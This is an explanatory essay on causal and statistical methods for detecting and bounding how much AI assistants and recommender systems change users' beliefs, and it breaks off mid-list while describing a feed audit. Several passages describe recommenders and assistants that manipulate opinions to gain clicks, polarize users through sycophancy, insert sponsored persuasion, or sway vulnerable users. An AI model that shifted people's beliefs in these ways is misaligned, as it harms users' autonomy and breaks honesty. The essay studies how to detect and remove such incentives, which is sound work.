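People who skip a survey may still leave a transcript. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) use a language model's ratings of each transcript to narrow the bounds. The ratings don't have to be accurate, because the method assumes only that among people with the same true answer and recorded characteristics, the model's rating is unrelated to whether they responded. Chen and colleagues call a rating that meets this condition a weak shadow variable.

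Suppose 600 out of 1,000 users answer, and 360 of them believe the claim. Without further information, the share of believers among all 1,000 is between 36% and 76%. A language model then flags the transcripts of users who seem to believe the claim. It flags 80% of the believers who answered, 30% of the non-believers who answered, and 50% of the people who didn't answer. If the 80% and 30% rates also hold for people who didn't answer, the share of believers among them is (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 40%, by the same formula that corrected misreported beliefs. The total is then 360 + 160 = 520 believers, or 52%.

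When there are more than two possible answers, a yes-or-no label usually gives only a range for the share of people who hold each one. Suppose the model gives a yes label to 20% of people who disagree, 50% of those who are unsure and 80% of those who agree. If it gives a yes label to half of the people who didn't respond, they could all be unsure, or half could agree and half disagree, so the share who agree is between 0% and 50%. Chen and colleagues find the ends of such ranges with two linear programs.

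They also allow the main assumption to fail by a limited amount. Their sensitivity parameter caps how far the model's label can change the odds of not responding among people with the same true answer, much as Λ limits hidden confounding. If the label can change those odds by a factor of up to 1.2, the 52% in the example becomes a range of about 48% to 56%.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. They used language models to simulate which customers would leave a rating. The range for the mean rating averaged 0.23 points wide, 89% narrower than the 2.05 points without the language model's ratings. The narrowest ranges came from yes-or-no questions about whether the customer's problem was solved. Prompts that included a customer's personal profile were more likely to break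 the main assumption, because they picked up traits that also affect whether someone responds.

Real non-response may follow a different pattern from simulated non-response, and the experiment estimated an average rating, not the effect of a treatment. To estimate an effect, an analyst would apply the method to each group separately and take the difference between the averages. Even then, the method would recover only the answers that non-respondents would have given, including any distortion in those answers. It is also harder to tell from a transcript what a user believes than whether a problem was solved, since the user may never state the belief.

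### When the AI helped to write the evidence

A company might skip the survey and have a language model infer every user's beliefs from transcripts. But the assistant influences what users write. They may repeat its phrases, answer its leading questions or write "good point" to end the conversation.

Suppose half of all users believe a claim and the assistant changes nobody's mind. When the assistant replies neutrally, the language model labels 80% of believers and 30% of non-believers as believers. When the assistant argues for the claim, users echo its wording, and these rates rise to 90% and 40%. The model then labels 65% of these users as believers, compared with 55% of users who got neutral replies. An analyst who corrects both figures with the error rates from neutral conversations gets 70% and 50%, which doubles the gap from 10 points to 20 even though the true effect is zero.

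Hiding the assistant's messages from the language model wouldn't solve this, because the user's own messages echo them. Measuring the error rates separately in each group would help, but researchers would have to check the labels against people's reports, which the assistant may also have distorted. A better source of evidence is something the user writes later, without the assistant and for a different reader. The assistant could still have influenced the wording, but the user would have less reason to please it.

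The problem gets worse if the assistant acts on what it infers. *Mental AI* (2026), a conceptual preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, describes a system that infers anxiety from a person's language and adjusts its questions and advice accordingly. If the person later reports feeling anxious, the system may have detected anxiety that was already there, caused it, or taught the person to describe an unchanged feeling as anxiety. The system would look accurate in all three cases. *Mental AI* therefore distinguishes a person's mental state from their interpretation of it and from the behaviour that others observe, since a system can change any one of these without changing the others.

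To test whether acting on the inference has an effect, an experimenter can let the system make the inference for everyone but use it in only a random half of conversations. If people in that half later report more anxiety, using the inference changed either their feelings or how they report them. To tell which, the experimenter needs a measure of anxiety that doesn't depend on self-report, or a limit on how much the system could have changed people's reports.

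## Can one tell whether a system gets its results by changing the user's mind?

A recommender can change its users' opinions without getting more clicks as a result, for example if people click on political posts because of the headlines and a few of them then change their views. It can also get more clicks because opinions have changed, for example if angrier users click more. The shift in opinion could be the same size in both cases, so even a perfect measurement of it wouldn't distinguish them. The recommender has an incentive to shift opinions only in the second case, where further training to maximise clicks would tend to make it shift them more.

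### A test for incentives

Everitt and colleagues analyse incentives with the diagrams described earlier, which they call causal influence diagrams. As well as a decision node, these have a utility node for what the system is trained to maximise. In their recommender example, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks:

posts → opinion → clicks, together with posts → clicks

The system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinion when, under every optimal policy, the expected number of clicks would change if the user saw the same posts but had the opinion that some other posts would have produced. Suppose 50% of users click on political posts and 30% click on apolitical ones, so the best policy is to show political posts. If users saw the political posts but had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, suppose only 20% would click. The click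 rate would fall from 50% to 20%, so the system has an incentive to control opinion.

The graphical test doesn't need these numbers. An incentive is possible under some set of numbers if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the opinion to the utility. The actual numbers may not create one, so graphical tests can overestimate incentives, as Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) warn in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

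Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, instead of real clicks. The recommender would then get no reward for changing the user's opinions. The model has to predict what the user would click on with their original opinions, so they propose training it on how each post would do if offered on its own. The posts with the most predicted clicks might still change opinions as a side effect, and the definition of an incentive deliberately excludes such effects.

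### One user in two situations

Let Y(a, b) be 1 if a user would click after seeing posts *a* while holding opinion *b*, and 0 otherwise. Political posts are 1 and apolitical posts are 0, and B(1) and B(0) are the opinions the user would hold after each. The effect of political posts on clicks then has two parts:

- effect not through opinion = average of Y(1, B(0)) − Y(0, B(0)) = 20 − 30 = −10 points
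- effect through opinion = average of Y(1, B(1)) − Y(1, B(0)) = 50 − 20 = +30 points

Statisticians call these the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect. They add up to the total effect of 20 points. In this invented case, the political posts put users off and get more clicks only because they change opinions.

Both parts depend on Y(1, B(0)), which describes a user who saw the political posts but has the opinion they would have had without them. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, point out that nobody can ever observe this, and that some statisticians are uncomfortable with estimating such quantities. An experiment that randomises the posts reveals the 50% and the 30% but not the 20%.

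Suppose an experimenter could also set users' opinions. If no hidden variable influenced both opinions and clicks, and opinion were the only step between the post and the click, experiments would be enough to determine both effects. But they may not be enough if there are more steps. For example, the first post may affect how long a user stays on the site. Staying longer gives the user more chances to click, and also exposes them to more posts that change their opinion. To isolate the effect that doesn't go through opinion, we would have to imagine a user who stays as long as they would after the political post, but whose opinion develops as if they had stayed as long as they would after the apolitical post.

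Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like time on site a recanting witness, and prove that when there is one, no set of experiments can determine the effect that doesn't go through opinion. This is because experiments don't show how the same person would behave in both situations. Suppose two thirds of users stay long after an apolitical post and one third after a political post. Perhaps a third always stay long, a third never do, and a third do so only after an apolitical post. Or perhaps two thirds stay long only after an apolitical post and the other third only after a political one, so the choice of post affects how long every user stays. Every experiment would give the same results in both cases, but this effect could differ.

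*On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) derives bounds for this kind of problem. The ends of its range come from assuming two extreme cases. In this example, the users most inclined to stay after one post are either the most or the least inclined to stay after the other.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) replaces the two-situation comparison with questions that a future trial could answer. If a post's headline affected clicks only directly, and its text affected them only by changing opinions, researchers could test the political headline with the apolitical text. This would work only if the two parts had separate effects, but a headline can change opinions too.

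### Removing the reward for changing minds

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training systems only on the effect that doesn't run through the user's mind. They call part of the world "delicate" if what is desirable there is hard to specify and deliberate influence could easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example.

Their path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate state developed as it would after a default action. In the example, with apolitical posts as the default, political posts would score 20 instead of 50 and apolitical posts would still score 30, so a system trained this way would show apolitical posts. A designer can work out how opinions would have developed by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how opinions usually change, or holding opinions at their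 starting point. Carroll and colleagues' penalty discourages shifts whatever their cause, while a path-specific objective only stops the system from gaining reward through the shifts it causes.

A small simulation illustrates this difference. An agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path for a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path for a reward of 1. But if it pushes the person in through a random error, it then takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender trained this way could still exploit opinions that had changed for other reasons.

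Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't determine the effects used in their objective beyond a single time step, because of the result from Avin and colleagues. A designer can compute these effects in a simulation, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that milder assumptions could give bounds in some cases. Even an inaccurate estimate of how opinions would have developed removes the system's incentive to change them, as long as its actions can't affect the estimate.

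They also tested the objective on a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, over 100 random seeds. In the simulation, users became more interested in the topics they saw. All three ways of estimating the default reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

Preferences still drifted, and even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift. Accurate recommendations cause more because they show people the same topics more often. A system can therefore change its users without having an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad, and they concede that stability seems hard to prove.

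### How much of the effect could run through opinion?

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns users to political or apolitical posts, then records their clicks and whether they hold the opinion the political posts promote. For now, assume everyone reports their opinion accurately.

| Posts | Click, hold the opinion | Don't click, hold it | Click, don't hold it | Don't click, don't hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
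| Political | 25% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Apolitical | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% |

As before, political posts raise clicks from 30% to 50%. They also raise the share of users who hold the opinion from 40% to 45%. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) presents bounds for such data that Arvid Sjölander derived in 2009 using linear programming. This table shows the bounds for this example.

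| Assumptions beyond random assignment | Effect not through opinion, in points | Effect through opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | −30 to +70 | −50 to +50 |
| No step ever works in the opposite direction | +15 to +20 | 0 to +5 |
| Nothing else links opinion and clicks | +19.5 | +0.5 |

Without further assumptions, the missing click rate, for political posts with the other opinion, could be anything from 0% to 100%. Recording opinions doesn't narrow this range, because nobody knows which users would have held a different opinion after the other posts. The manipulative recommender described earlier, with effects of −10 and +30, fits this data exactly. At least 30% of its users must have changed their minds, some adopting the opinion and others dropping it, even though the share who hold it rose by only 5 points.

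Recording opinions can help when few users could have changed theirs. If 95% of users held the opinion in both groups, at most 10% could have changed it, so the effect through opinion would be between −10 and +10 points. But random assignment alone can never rule out a zero effect through opinion, since opinions might have no influence on clicks. It can sometimes show that the effect through other routes is above or below zero.

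The second row rests on three assumptions: political posts never make anyone drop the opinion, they never make anyone less likely to click if their opinion stays the same, and holding the opinion never makes anyone less likely to click. Under these assumptions, only 5% of users can have changed their opinion, so at most 5 of the 20 extra points can have come from changed opinions. The assumptions rule out the manipulative recommender in advance, because its political posts put people off.

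This narrow range also depends on having measured opinions. With only the clicks and the same assumptions, the effect through opinion could be from 0 to 20 points. Distorted reports also widen the range, but by less. If political posts made users 5 percentage points less likely to admit to the opinion, the true rise could be 10 points instead of 5, and the effect through opinion could also be as large as 10.

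### How strong would a hidden trait have to be?

The single numbers in the last row come from comparing users who saw the same posts. Among users who saw political posts, 56% of those who held the opinion clicked, compared with 45% of the others. If this gap of about 10 points is entirely due to the opinion, raising the share who hold it by 5 points adds only half a point to the click rate. But a hidden trait, such as a general interest in politics, could influence both opinions and clicks. Randomly assigning the posts doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't randomise the opinions.

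Imai and colleagues measure the problem with ρ (rho), the correlation between the errors of two linear equations. One equation predicts the opinion from the treatment, and the other predicts the outcome from the treatment and the opinion. If a hidden trait makes both predictions wrong for the same people, the errors are correlated. Like Γ and Λ, ρ is a sensitivity parameter, so the analyst calculates the effect through opinion for a range of values. Without a limit on ρ, the data can't rule out any size of effect.

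The method has been applied to a 1997 experiment in which 136 students watched a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version framed the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. The public order version lowered tolerance for the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, although the confidence interval included zero. With ρ = 0, the estimated effect through students' concern for public order was −0.51, with a confidence interval from −0.97 to −0.05, so this concern seemed to account for nearly all of the change.

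The published averages and spreads imply that the effect through attitudes would vanish at a ρ of about −0.67. For that to happen, a single hidden trait would have to explain about two thirds of the remaining variation in both concern for order and tolerance, and push them in opposite directions. A weaker trait could make the sign uncertain once we allow for sampling error. Imai and colleagues worried mainly about political ideology, since conservatives tend to care more about public order and are sometimes more sympathetic to the Klan. That would make ρ positive, so the true effect through attitudes would be larger than the estimate.

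*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) gives an alternative for yes-or-no outcomes that doesn't need linear equations. In the posts example, the click rate for political posts with the other opinion would be 49.5% if there were no hidden trait. The method divides this rate by a factor that limits how much hidden traits can inflate it. With a factor of 4/3, the rate could be as low as 37%, so the effect through opinion is at most 13 percentage points and the effect not through opinion is at least 7.

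### The answer depends on the diagram

Suppose the posts change users' beliefs, their trust in the site and their mood, but only mood affects clicks. A diagram with three nodes shows a possible incentive to control mood but none to control belief. If an analyst merges the three into a single "state of mind" node, the diagram shows a possible incentive to control all of it. A designer who then treated the whole node as delicate might also remove good incentives. In their recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, because they considered it fine to earn loyalty through good service.

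Leaving a node out can make an incentive disappear from the diagram. If beliefs affect clicks only by changing how much users trust the site, the chain is posts → belief → trust → clicks. An analyst who omits trust has to draw an arrow straight from belief to clicks, or the diagram will wrongly show that the system has nothing to gain from changing beliefs.

Omitting trust also changes what the bounds mean. In the worked example, at least 15 of the 20 points don't run through opinion, but some or all of those 15 could come from winning users' trust. Suppose political posts also raised the share of users who trust the site by 12 points, and again no step worked in the opposite direction. Then up to 17% of users could have changed in opinion or trust. The effect through either one could be as large as 17 points, so only 3 points must have come from something else.

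The single estimate of 0.5 points is more fragile. It isn't valid if the posts change trust and trust then affects both opinions and clicks. Varying ρ doesn't solve this, because the method of Imai and colleagues covers only hidden traits that people had before the treatment. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* notes that the assumptions behind such estimates may fail unless the intermediate change happens soon after the treatment, which is a problem for beliefs that change over weeks of use.

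An analyst who records both opinion and trust can bound their effects separately. *Sharp nonparametric bounds for decomposition effects with two binary mediators* (Gabriel, Sachs and Sjölander, 2021) gives such bounds for a randomised trial in which the first intermediate variable can influence the second, and hidden traits can influence both variables and the outcome. Adding the second intermediate variable raises the number of possible types of person from 64 to 16,384.

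Gabriel and colleagues show that adding the range for one variable to the range for the other almost always gives a total range that is wider than necessary and can be uninformative. An analyst who wants to know how much of a system's success comes from changing the user's mind as a whole should therefore bound the joint effect directly.

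## Can an average effect of zero hide people who were changed?

Even in a perfect experiment, an average effect can hide changes that cancel out, like those caused by the manipulative recommender described earlier. Suppose a coin flip decides who uses an assistant, everyone answers the final question, and every answer is accurate. The researcher then learns what share of people believe a claim with the assistant and what share believe it without. But nobody is in both groups, so, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, a trial doesn't show what outcome each person would have had in the other group.

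*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an example from online platforms. Half of users click when shown the old version of a page, and half click when shown the new one. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker.

### How many people could have changed?

Let q₁ be the share who believe the claim with the assistant, q₀ the share who believe it without, and *t* the share who would believe it either way. The experiment reveals q₁ and q₀ but not *t*, and everyone belongs to one of four types:

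| | Would believe without the assistant | Wouldn't believe without it |
|---|---|---|
| Would believe with it | *t* (always believe) | q₁ − *t* (persuaded) |
| Wouldn't believe with it | q₀ − *t* (repelled) | 1 − q₁ − q₀ + *t* (never believe) |

No share can be negative, so *t* can't be larger than q₁ or q₀, or smaller than q₁ + q₀ − 1. These limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The share of people whose belief the assistant changed is the persuaded plus the repelled, or q₁ + q₀ − 2*t*, so it is largest when *t* is smallest.

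| Believe with the assistant | Believe without it | Average effect, in points | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% to 100% |
| 60% | 40% | +20 | 20% to 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0% to 20% |
| 3% | 1% | +2 | 2% to 4% |

The range is widest when opinion is evenly split and narrow when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because few people could then have changed.

### Two hypotheses, one set of data

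In the first row, Neyman's hypothesis that the average effect is zero is true. Fisher's hypothesis that the effect is zero for everyone may also be true, or every person may have been affected, and a larger experiment would not show which. *Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) expresses this with prediction intervals. A 95% prediction interval must contain the effect on a randomly chosen person with at least 95% probability, whatever the true pairing of outcomes. Unlike a confidence interval for the average effect, it generally doesn't shrink to a point as the sample grows.

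For a yes-or-no belief, the effect on one person is −1, 0 or +1. If the share of believers is between 5% and 95% in both groups, the only valid 95% prediction interval includes all three values. So for most disputed claims, we could not tell even with unlimited experimental data whether the assistant persuaded a given user, dissuaded them or had no effect.

When an outcome is rare, the average effect can be nonzero even though almost nobody was changed. Zhang and Richardson simulated a trial of 50,000 people in which a treatment cured 3%, harmed 1% and did nothing to the rest. The average effect was about 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 2.2, which rejects Neyman's hypothesis that the average effect is zero. Only 3% of treated people and 1% of untreated people had the good outcome, so the treatment can have affected at most about 4% of people, and the 95% prediction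 interval for a person's effect contains only zero. Zhang and Richardson call this evidence for Fisher's hypothesis that the effect is zero for everyone, but it supports only the weaker claim that the effect is zero for at least 95% of people, because a nonzero average refutes Fisher's hypothesis too.

### Asking people beforehand

A measurement taken before the conversation can narrow the range a lot. Suppose an earlier survey divides users into two equal halves. With or without the assistant, users in the first half have a 90% chance of holding the belief at the end of the study, and users in the second half have a 10% chance. Overall, 50% hold the belief in either case, so without the survey the share changed could be anything up to 100%. With the survey, the third row of the table applies to the first half, where at most 20% can have changed. The same limit applies to the second half,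 where at most 10% can have adopted the belief and 10% dropped it. The upper bound for all users falls from 100% to 20%.

Kallus proved that this method, which applies the bounds to each kind of person and then averages, gives the sharp bounds. He focuses on the fraction harmed, so an analyst must first decide which direction counts as harm. If the claim is true and losing a true belief is the harm, then

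- smallest share harmed = average over groups of max(q₀ − q₁, 0)
- largest share harmed = average over groups of min(q₀, 1 − q₁)

In the example, between 0% and 10% of users lost the belief. Kallus also converts this fraction into the average effect on the people who fare worst. The assistant's average effect on the worst-affected fifth of users could be from 0 to −50 percentage points, although its average effect on all users is exactly zero.

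The range shrinks to a single number only if, within almost every group, everyone has the same outcome in at least one arm of the experiment. Beliefs are rarely that predictable, because people also change their minds between surveys for reasons unrelated to the assistant. These changes keep the upper bound above zero even if the assistant has no effect. For the upper bound to fall to 2%, the earlier survey would have to predict the later belief with 99% accuracy.

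An analyst could instead assume how the outcomes pair up. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) studies an assumption called comonotonicity. It means that if Ann would have a higher outcome than Bob without the treatment, she wouldn't have a lower one with it. This is reasonable if the treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, or if one hidden trait drives both potential outcomes in the same direction. But for a yes-or-no belief, it sets *t* to its largest possible value. If 50% believe the claim in both groups, assuming comonotonicity means assuming that the assistant changed nobody's belief.

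### Shifts in opposite directions

An assistant that agrees with its users may polarize them. Suppose it raises the share who believe a claim from 70% to 80% among people who were sympathetic at the start, and lowers it from 30% to 20% among an equal number of sceptics. The overall share stays at 50%, so the average effect is zero. But splitting the users by starting position shows that the assistant changed the beliefs of at least 10% of them and at most 50%.

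*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a design that can detect this. It estimates the effect of an AI chat separately for people who first leaned towards a higher choice and people who leaned towards a lower one, then subtracts the second effect from the first. In the example above, that difference is 10 − (−10) = 20 points, while the average effect is zero.

Another approach averages the size of each person's change and ignores its direction. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that people's belief ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, differed before and after talking to a language model by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another. It found no evidence that the conversations narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, so measuring only that gap would have missed these changes. But the averages also include random error in the answers. If each rating had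 an error with a standard deviation of 1 point, people whose beliefs never changed would show an average difference of about 1.1 points. The averages should therefore be compared with the same calculation for people who had no such conversation.

A difference in the spread of beliefs between the two groups can also show that the assistant changed people when the average effect is zero. Suppose beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 follow a bell curve centred on 50 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 15 with the assistant and 10 without. The effects on individuals must then vary, with a standard deviation between 5 and 25 points. The minimum comes from pairing people by rank (comonotonicity), and the maximum from pairing the highest in one group with the lowest in the other. Ji and colleagues give a version of the lower bound that also uses what researchers know about people in advance.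 An equal spread in the two groups would not show that nobody changed, since users could have swapped positions on the scale.

### Testing for the largest effect

Fisher's randomization test calculates how often randomly reassigning people to groups would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment did nothing. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021) proved in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* that, for many versions of this test, rejecting "the effect is zero for everyone" in favour of a positive effect also rejects "the effect is zero or negative for everyone". Repeating the test with other values in place of zero gives a lower limit on the largest individual effect. An extension gives lower limits on the second largest effect, the third largest and so on.

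They applied this to a study of benzene, an industrial chemical, that compared 20 exposed shoe workers with 20 similar unexposed people. Treating exposure as if it had been assigned at random, they concluded with 90% confidence that benzene raises the share of damaged cells in at least 15 of the 40 people, and by at least 5 points in at least nine of them.

The method can detect affected people even when the average effect is misleading. In one simulation, a treatment raised the outcome by 2 for 95% of 120 people and lowered it by 50 for the rest, so the average effect was slightly negative. The test's lower limit on the number of people who benefited still averaged about 36. In another simulation, individual effects varied but averaged zero, and the usual comparison of means had almost no power to detect anyone with a positive effect. A statistic that counts how often the highest outcome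 in a small random group belongs to a treated person did much better, because the varied effects produced more extreme outcomes in the treated group. No statistic would have helped if the treatment had left the overall distribution of outcomes unchanged.

These limits can set a minimum for the effect on the most affected person, but never a maximum. A researcher can therefore use them to prove that an assistant influenced somebody, but not to rule it out.

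### How many people were unaffected?

For answers such as "disagree", "unsure" and "agree", Zhang and Richardson give sharp bounds on the share of people who would answer the same way in both conditions. The upper bound is the sum of the smaller of the two groups' shares for each answer. In the survey example given earlier, 25%, 35% and 40% chose the three answers with the AI, compared with 10%, 60% and 30% without it. The smaller shares are 10%, 35% and 30%, so at most 75% of people would answer the same way in both conditions. The AI therefore changed the answers of at least a quarter of people, even though the average answer, scored −1, 0 or 1, differed by only 0.05.

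The lower bound on the unaffected share here is zero. It rises above zero only if the shares giving the same answer in the two groups add up to more than 100%. For example, if 80% were unsure with the AI and 80% were unsure without it, at least 60% would be unsure either way.

Lee's (2026) Duke University doctoral dissertation, *Experimental Design and Partial Identification for Ordinal Outcomes*, derives sharp bounds on the same quantity and proposes a remedy for a lower bound of zero. The analyst states a minimal belief about how likely the treatment is to have no effect on a person, and the method calculates how much this belief raises the lower bound. The belief is in effect a sensitivity parameter. It can be useful when outside evidence supports it, but a company that used it to argue that its assistant doesn't change people would be assuming part of its conclusion.

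### The persuasion rate

An average effect also depends on how many people there were left to persuade. If an assistant raises belief from 90% to 95%, the effect is only 5 points, but half of those who didn't already believe the claim may have come round. The persuasion rate is the share of people who would hold a view, or take an action, after a message, among those who otherwise wouldn't. Jun and Lee (2022), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, give sharp bounds for it when the outcome is yes or no:

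max(0, (q₁ − q₀) / (1 − q₀)) ≤ persuasion rate ≤ min(q₁ / (1 − q₀), 1)

With 60% and 40% in the two groups, the rate is between 33% and 100%. With 50% in both, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the message never pushes anyone away (the monotone response assumption), the rate equals the lower bound. Shifts also can't cancel out under this assumption, so an average effect of zero would mean that the message changed nobody. Jun and Lee defend the assumption by arguing that persuasive messages have a direction, but persuasion can backfire.

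Many studies use a different formula, which Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan proposed in 2007 to measure how Fox News affected voting. They used the channel's availability on local cable as an instrument. Their formula divides the effect on people who watch because the channel is available by the share of the whole population who wouldn't vote Republican without watching it. Jun and Lee show that the result generally isn't the persuasion rate for any group, often overstates it, and can exceed 100%.

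In the earlier example of an assistant offered at random, the offer raised belief from 44% to 50%, and 60% of people took it up. The 2007 formula gives a persuasion rate of (0.06 / 0.60) / 0.56, or about 18%. Besides the exclusion assumption, Jun and Lee assume that the offer never makes anyone less likely to use the assistant and that the assistant never pushes anyone away from the claim. The persuasion rate for the whole population is then between 11% and 52%. It is 11% if the people who declined can't be persuaded, and 52% if the assistant would have persuaded every non-believer among them.

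*Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) applies the same bounds where a cutoff determines who gets a message. For example, if a platform gave users access to an assistant at age 18, researchers could compare users just above and below that age. The result would apply only to people near the cutoff.

### Is subgroup analysis enough?

Checking the average effect in every important subgroup is worthwhile because it would expose the opposed shifts among sympathisers and sceptics. But a company that finds no average effect in any subgroup can still miss changes within one. In the example with the earlier survey, the average effect was zero in both halves, and up to 20% of users could still have changed.

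A finding for one subgroup may also not hold for a smaller group inside it. Zhang and Richardson construct an experiment in which 95% of a subgroup would have a good outcome with the treatment and 5% would have one without it, so the treatment must help at least 90% of them. A quarter of this subgroup share a further trait, and among them the figures are 80% and 20%. This guarantees only that the treatment helps at least 60% of these people, and it could harm up to 20%.

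In practice, a small average effect can also hide a large effect on a small, vulnerable group. Suppose 2% of users are unusually suggestible, and an assistant raises the share of them who hold a false belief from 10% to 40% without affecting anyone else. The average effect over all users is 0.6 points, well inside the 2-point equivalence margin used earlier. A study of 1,000 people would include about 20 suggestible users, 10 in each study arm, and the margin of error for the effect on them would be about 36 points. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take nearly 13,000 participants, and the researchers would have to know in advance which trait to record.

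The bounds for the whole population can be more informative here if the false belief is rare. If 1% of all users hold it without the assistant and 1.6% with it, the assistant persuaded between 0.6% and 1.6% of them, whether or not anyone recorded who was suggestible. In a service with 100 million similar users, that is between 600,000 and 1.6 million people.

Using more background information tightens the bounds, but searching through many subgroups can turn up chance patterns. Ji and colleagues partly solve this problem for randomised experiments. Their method lets an analyst try several sets of background variables and prediction models, keep the tightest bound, and correct for having searched. The result still can't be narrower than the sharp bounds for the recorded variables.

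Going further requires either assumptions about how each person's two outcomes are related or a different kind of data. Zhang and Richardson mention crossover studies, in which each person experiences both conditions in turn. That can work for a pill that wears off within a day, but someone persuaded by an assistant in the first week may still hold the belief in the second, when researchers need to measure what that person would think without the assistant.

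## Can influence be bounded without measuring minds?

Every method so far needs some evidence about what users believe, and that evidence is always incomplete or open to distortion. Another approach is to examine only the system's output. If an assistant sends a user exactly the messages the baseline would have sent, it can't change the user's mind relative to that baseline. If its messages nearly always match the baseline's, it can only rarely make a difference.

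A common measure of how far two sources of output differ is total variation distance. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, defines it for two probability distributions P and Q as

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum covers every possible output *x*. Suppose a baseline responds to a certain message by arguing for a claim 3% of the time and giving a fixed neutral reply 97% of the time. For the assistant, the figures are 5% and 95%. The distance is ½ × (0.02 + 0.02) = 2%.

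An equivalent definition, which appears in *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), explains why this number limits influence. Draw one reply from each source, and pair the draws so that they match as often as possible. The distance is the share of pairs that still differ. In the example, we can imagine 98% of users getting the same reply from both systems. If the system reaches users only through its replies, those users end up with the same beliefs either way. Even if all of the other 2% adopt the belief because of the assistant, the total changes by only 2 percentage points. Therefore

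|share holding the belief with the system − share with the baseline| ≤ TV

The same limit applies to any belief or preference, including ones nobody thought to ask about. This follows from the data-processing inequality. Whatever people do with the messages they receive, two sources can't be easier to tell apart from people's responses than from the messages themselves.

This approach avoids several of the earlier problems. It uses no survey, so reporting errors don't matter. If the auditor sends both systems the same messages, users' hidden beliefs can't confound the comparison, even over many turns. And if the distance is at most 2% for every message a user might write, no individual's chance of holding the belief can change by more than 2 percentage points. This rules out large shifts in opposite directions that average out to a small one.

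### From one exchange to fifty

Small differences add up over a conversation. Suppose each reply has a 2% chance of departing from the baseline, independently of the others. A conversation of 50 exchanges then has a 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% chance of containing no departure, so the change in belief is limited to about 64 points. To lower that limit to 2 points, the assistant could depart from the baseline in only about one exchange in 2,500.

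The limit also depends on how the departures are spread across conversations. It stays at 2 points if they all fall within the same 2% of conversations, but rises to 100 points if every conversation contains exactly one.

An assistant could reach the 64-point limit. One of Kontorovich's examples amounts to a system that sends a certain message in 2% of exchanges when the baseline never sends it. If that message convinces everyone who sees it, and nobody believes the claim otherwise, 64% of users believe it after 50 exchanges. In another example, the system takes one side in 51% of exchanges and the baseline does so in 49%. The distance per exchange is again 2%, but over 50 exchanges it is at most 14%, because chance variation hides most of the slant. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) notes that the distances for single exchanges don't determine the overall distance,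 even approximately. An auditor who knows how the replies differ, as well as how often, can therefore set a tighter limit.

### Same content, different words

The bound rests on three assumptions:

- The replies are the only route by which the system affects the user. This fails if people trust a reply more because of the company's name, or hear the assistant's arguments from friends.
- The baseline also produces output, and both systems face the same users. If the baseline is no system at all, every reply is a departure and the limit is 100 points.
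- The auditor knows how likely each system is to give each reply.

For language models, the bound is usually useless because a model can make the same point in so many ways. Suppose two assistants give the same advice, each picking at random from 1,000 phrasings, with no phrasing in common. The distance between them is 100%, so the bound allows any change in belief. The distance is also hard to estimate, because an auditor who never sees the same reply twice can't tell whether two assistants choose from the same set of replies or from completely different ones.

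The bound works much better if a company builds the baseline into the system. Suppose an assistant adds a sponsored paragraph to a random 0.5% of its replies and otherwise sends the ordinary assistant's reply word for word. Over ten exchanges, the sponsored paragraphs can change the share of users who hold any belief by at most 1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9 percentage points, however persuasive they are.

### Auditing a feed

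Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, apply the same principle to the feeds that platforms select for their users. Their audit enforces rules that require an algorithm to behave similarly for certain pairs of inputs. For example, a rule might require that left-leaning and right-leaning users see similar medical advice about COVID-19. The auditor needs only black-box access, which means running the algorithm on chosen inputs and seeing the results. The audit has four steps:

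1. Choose two inputs, such as two invented users who differ only in their politics.
2. Run the algorithm on both to get two feeds of *m* items each, with each item represented as a list of numbers.
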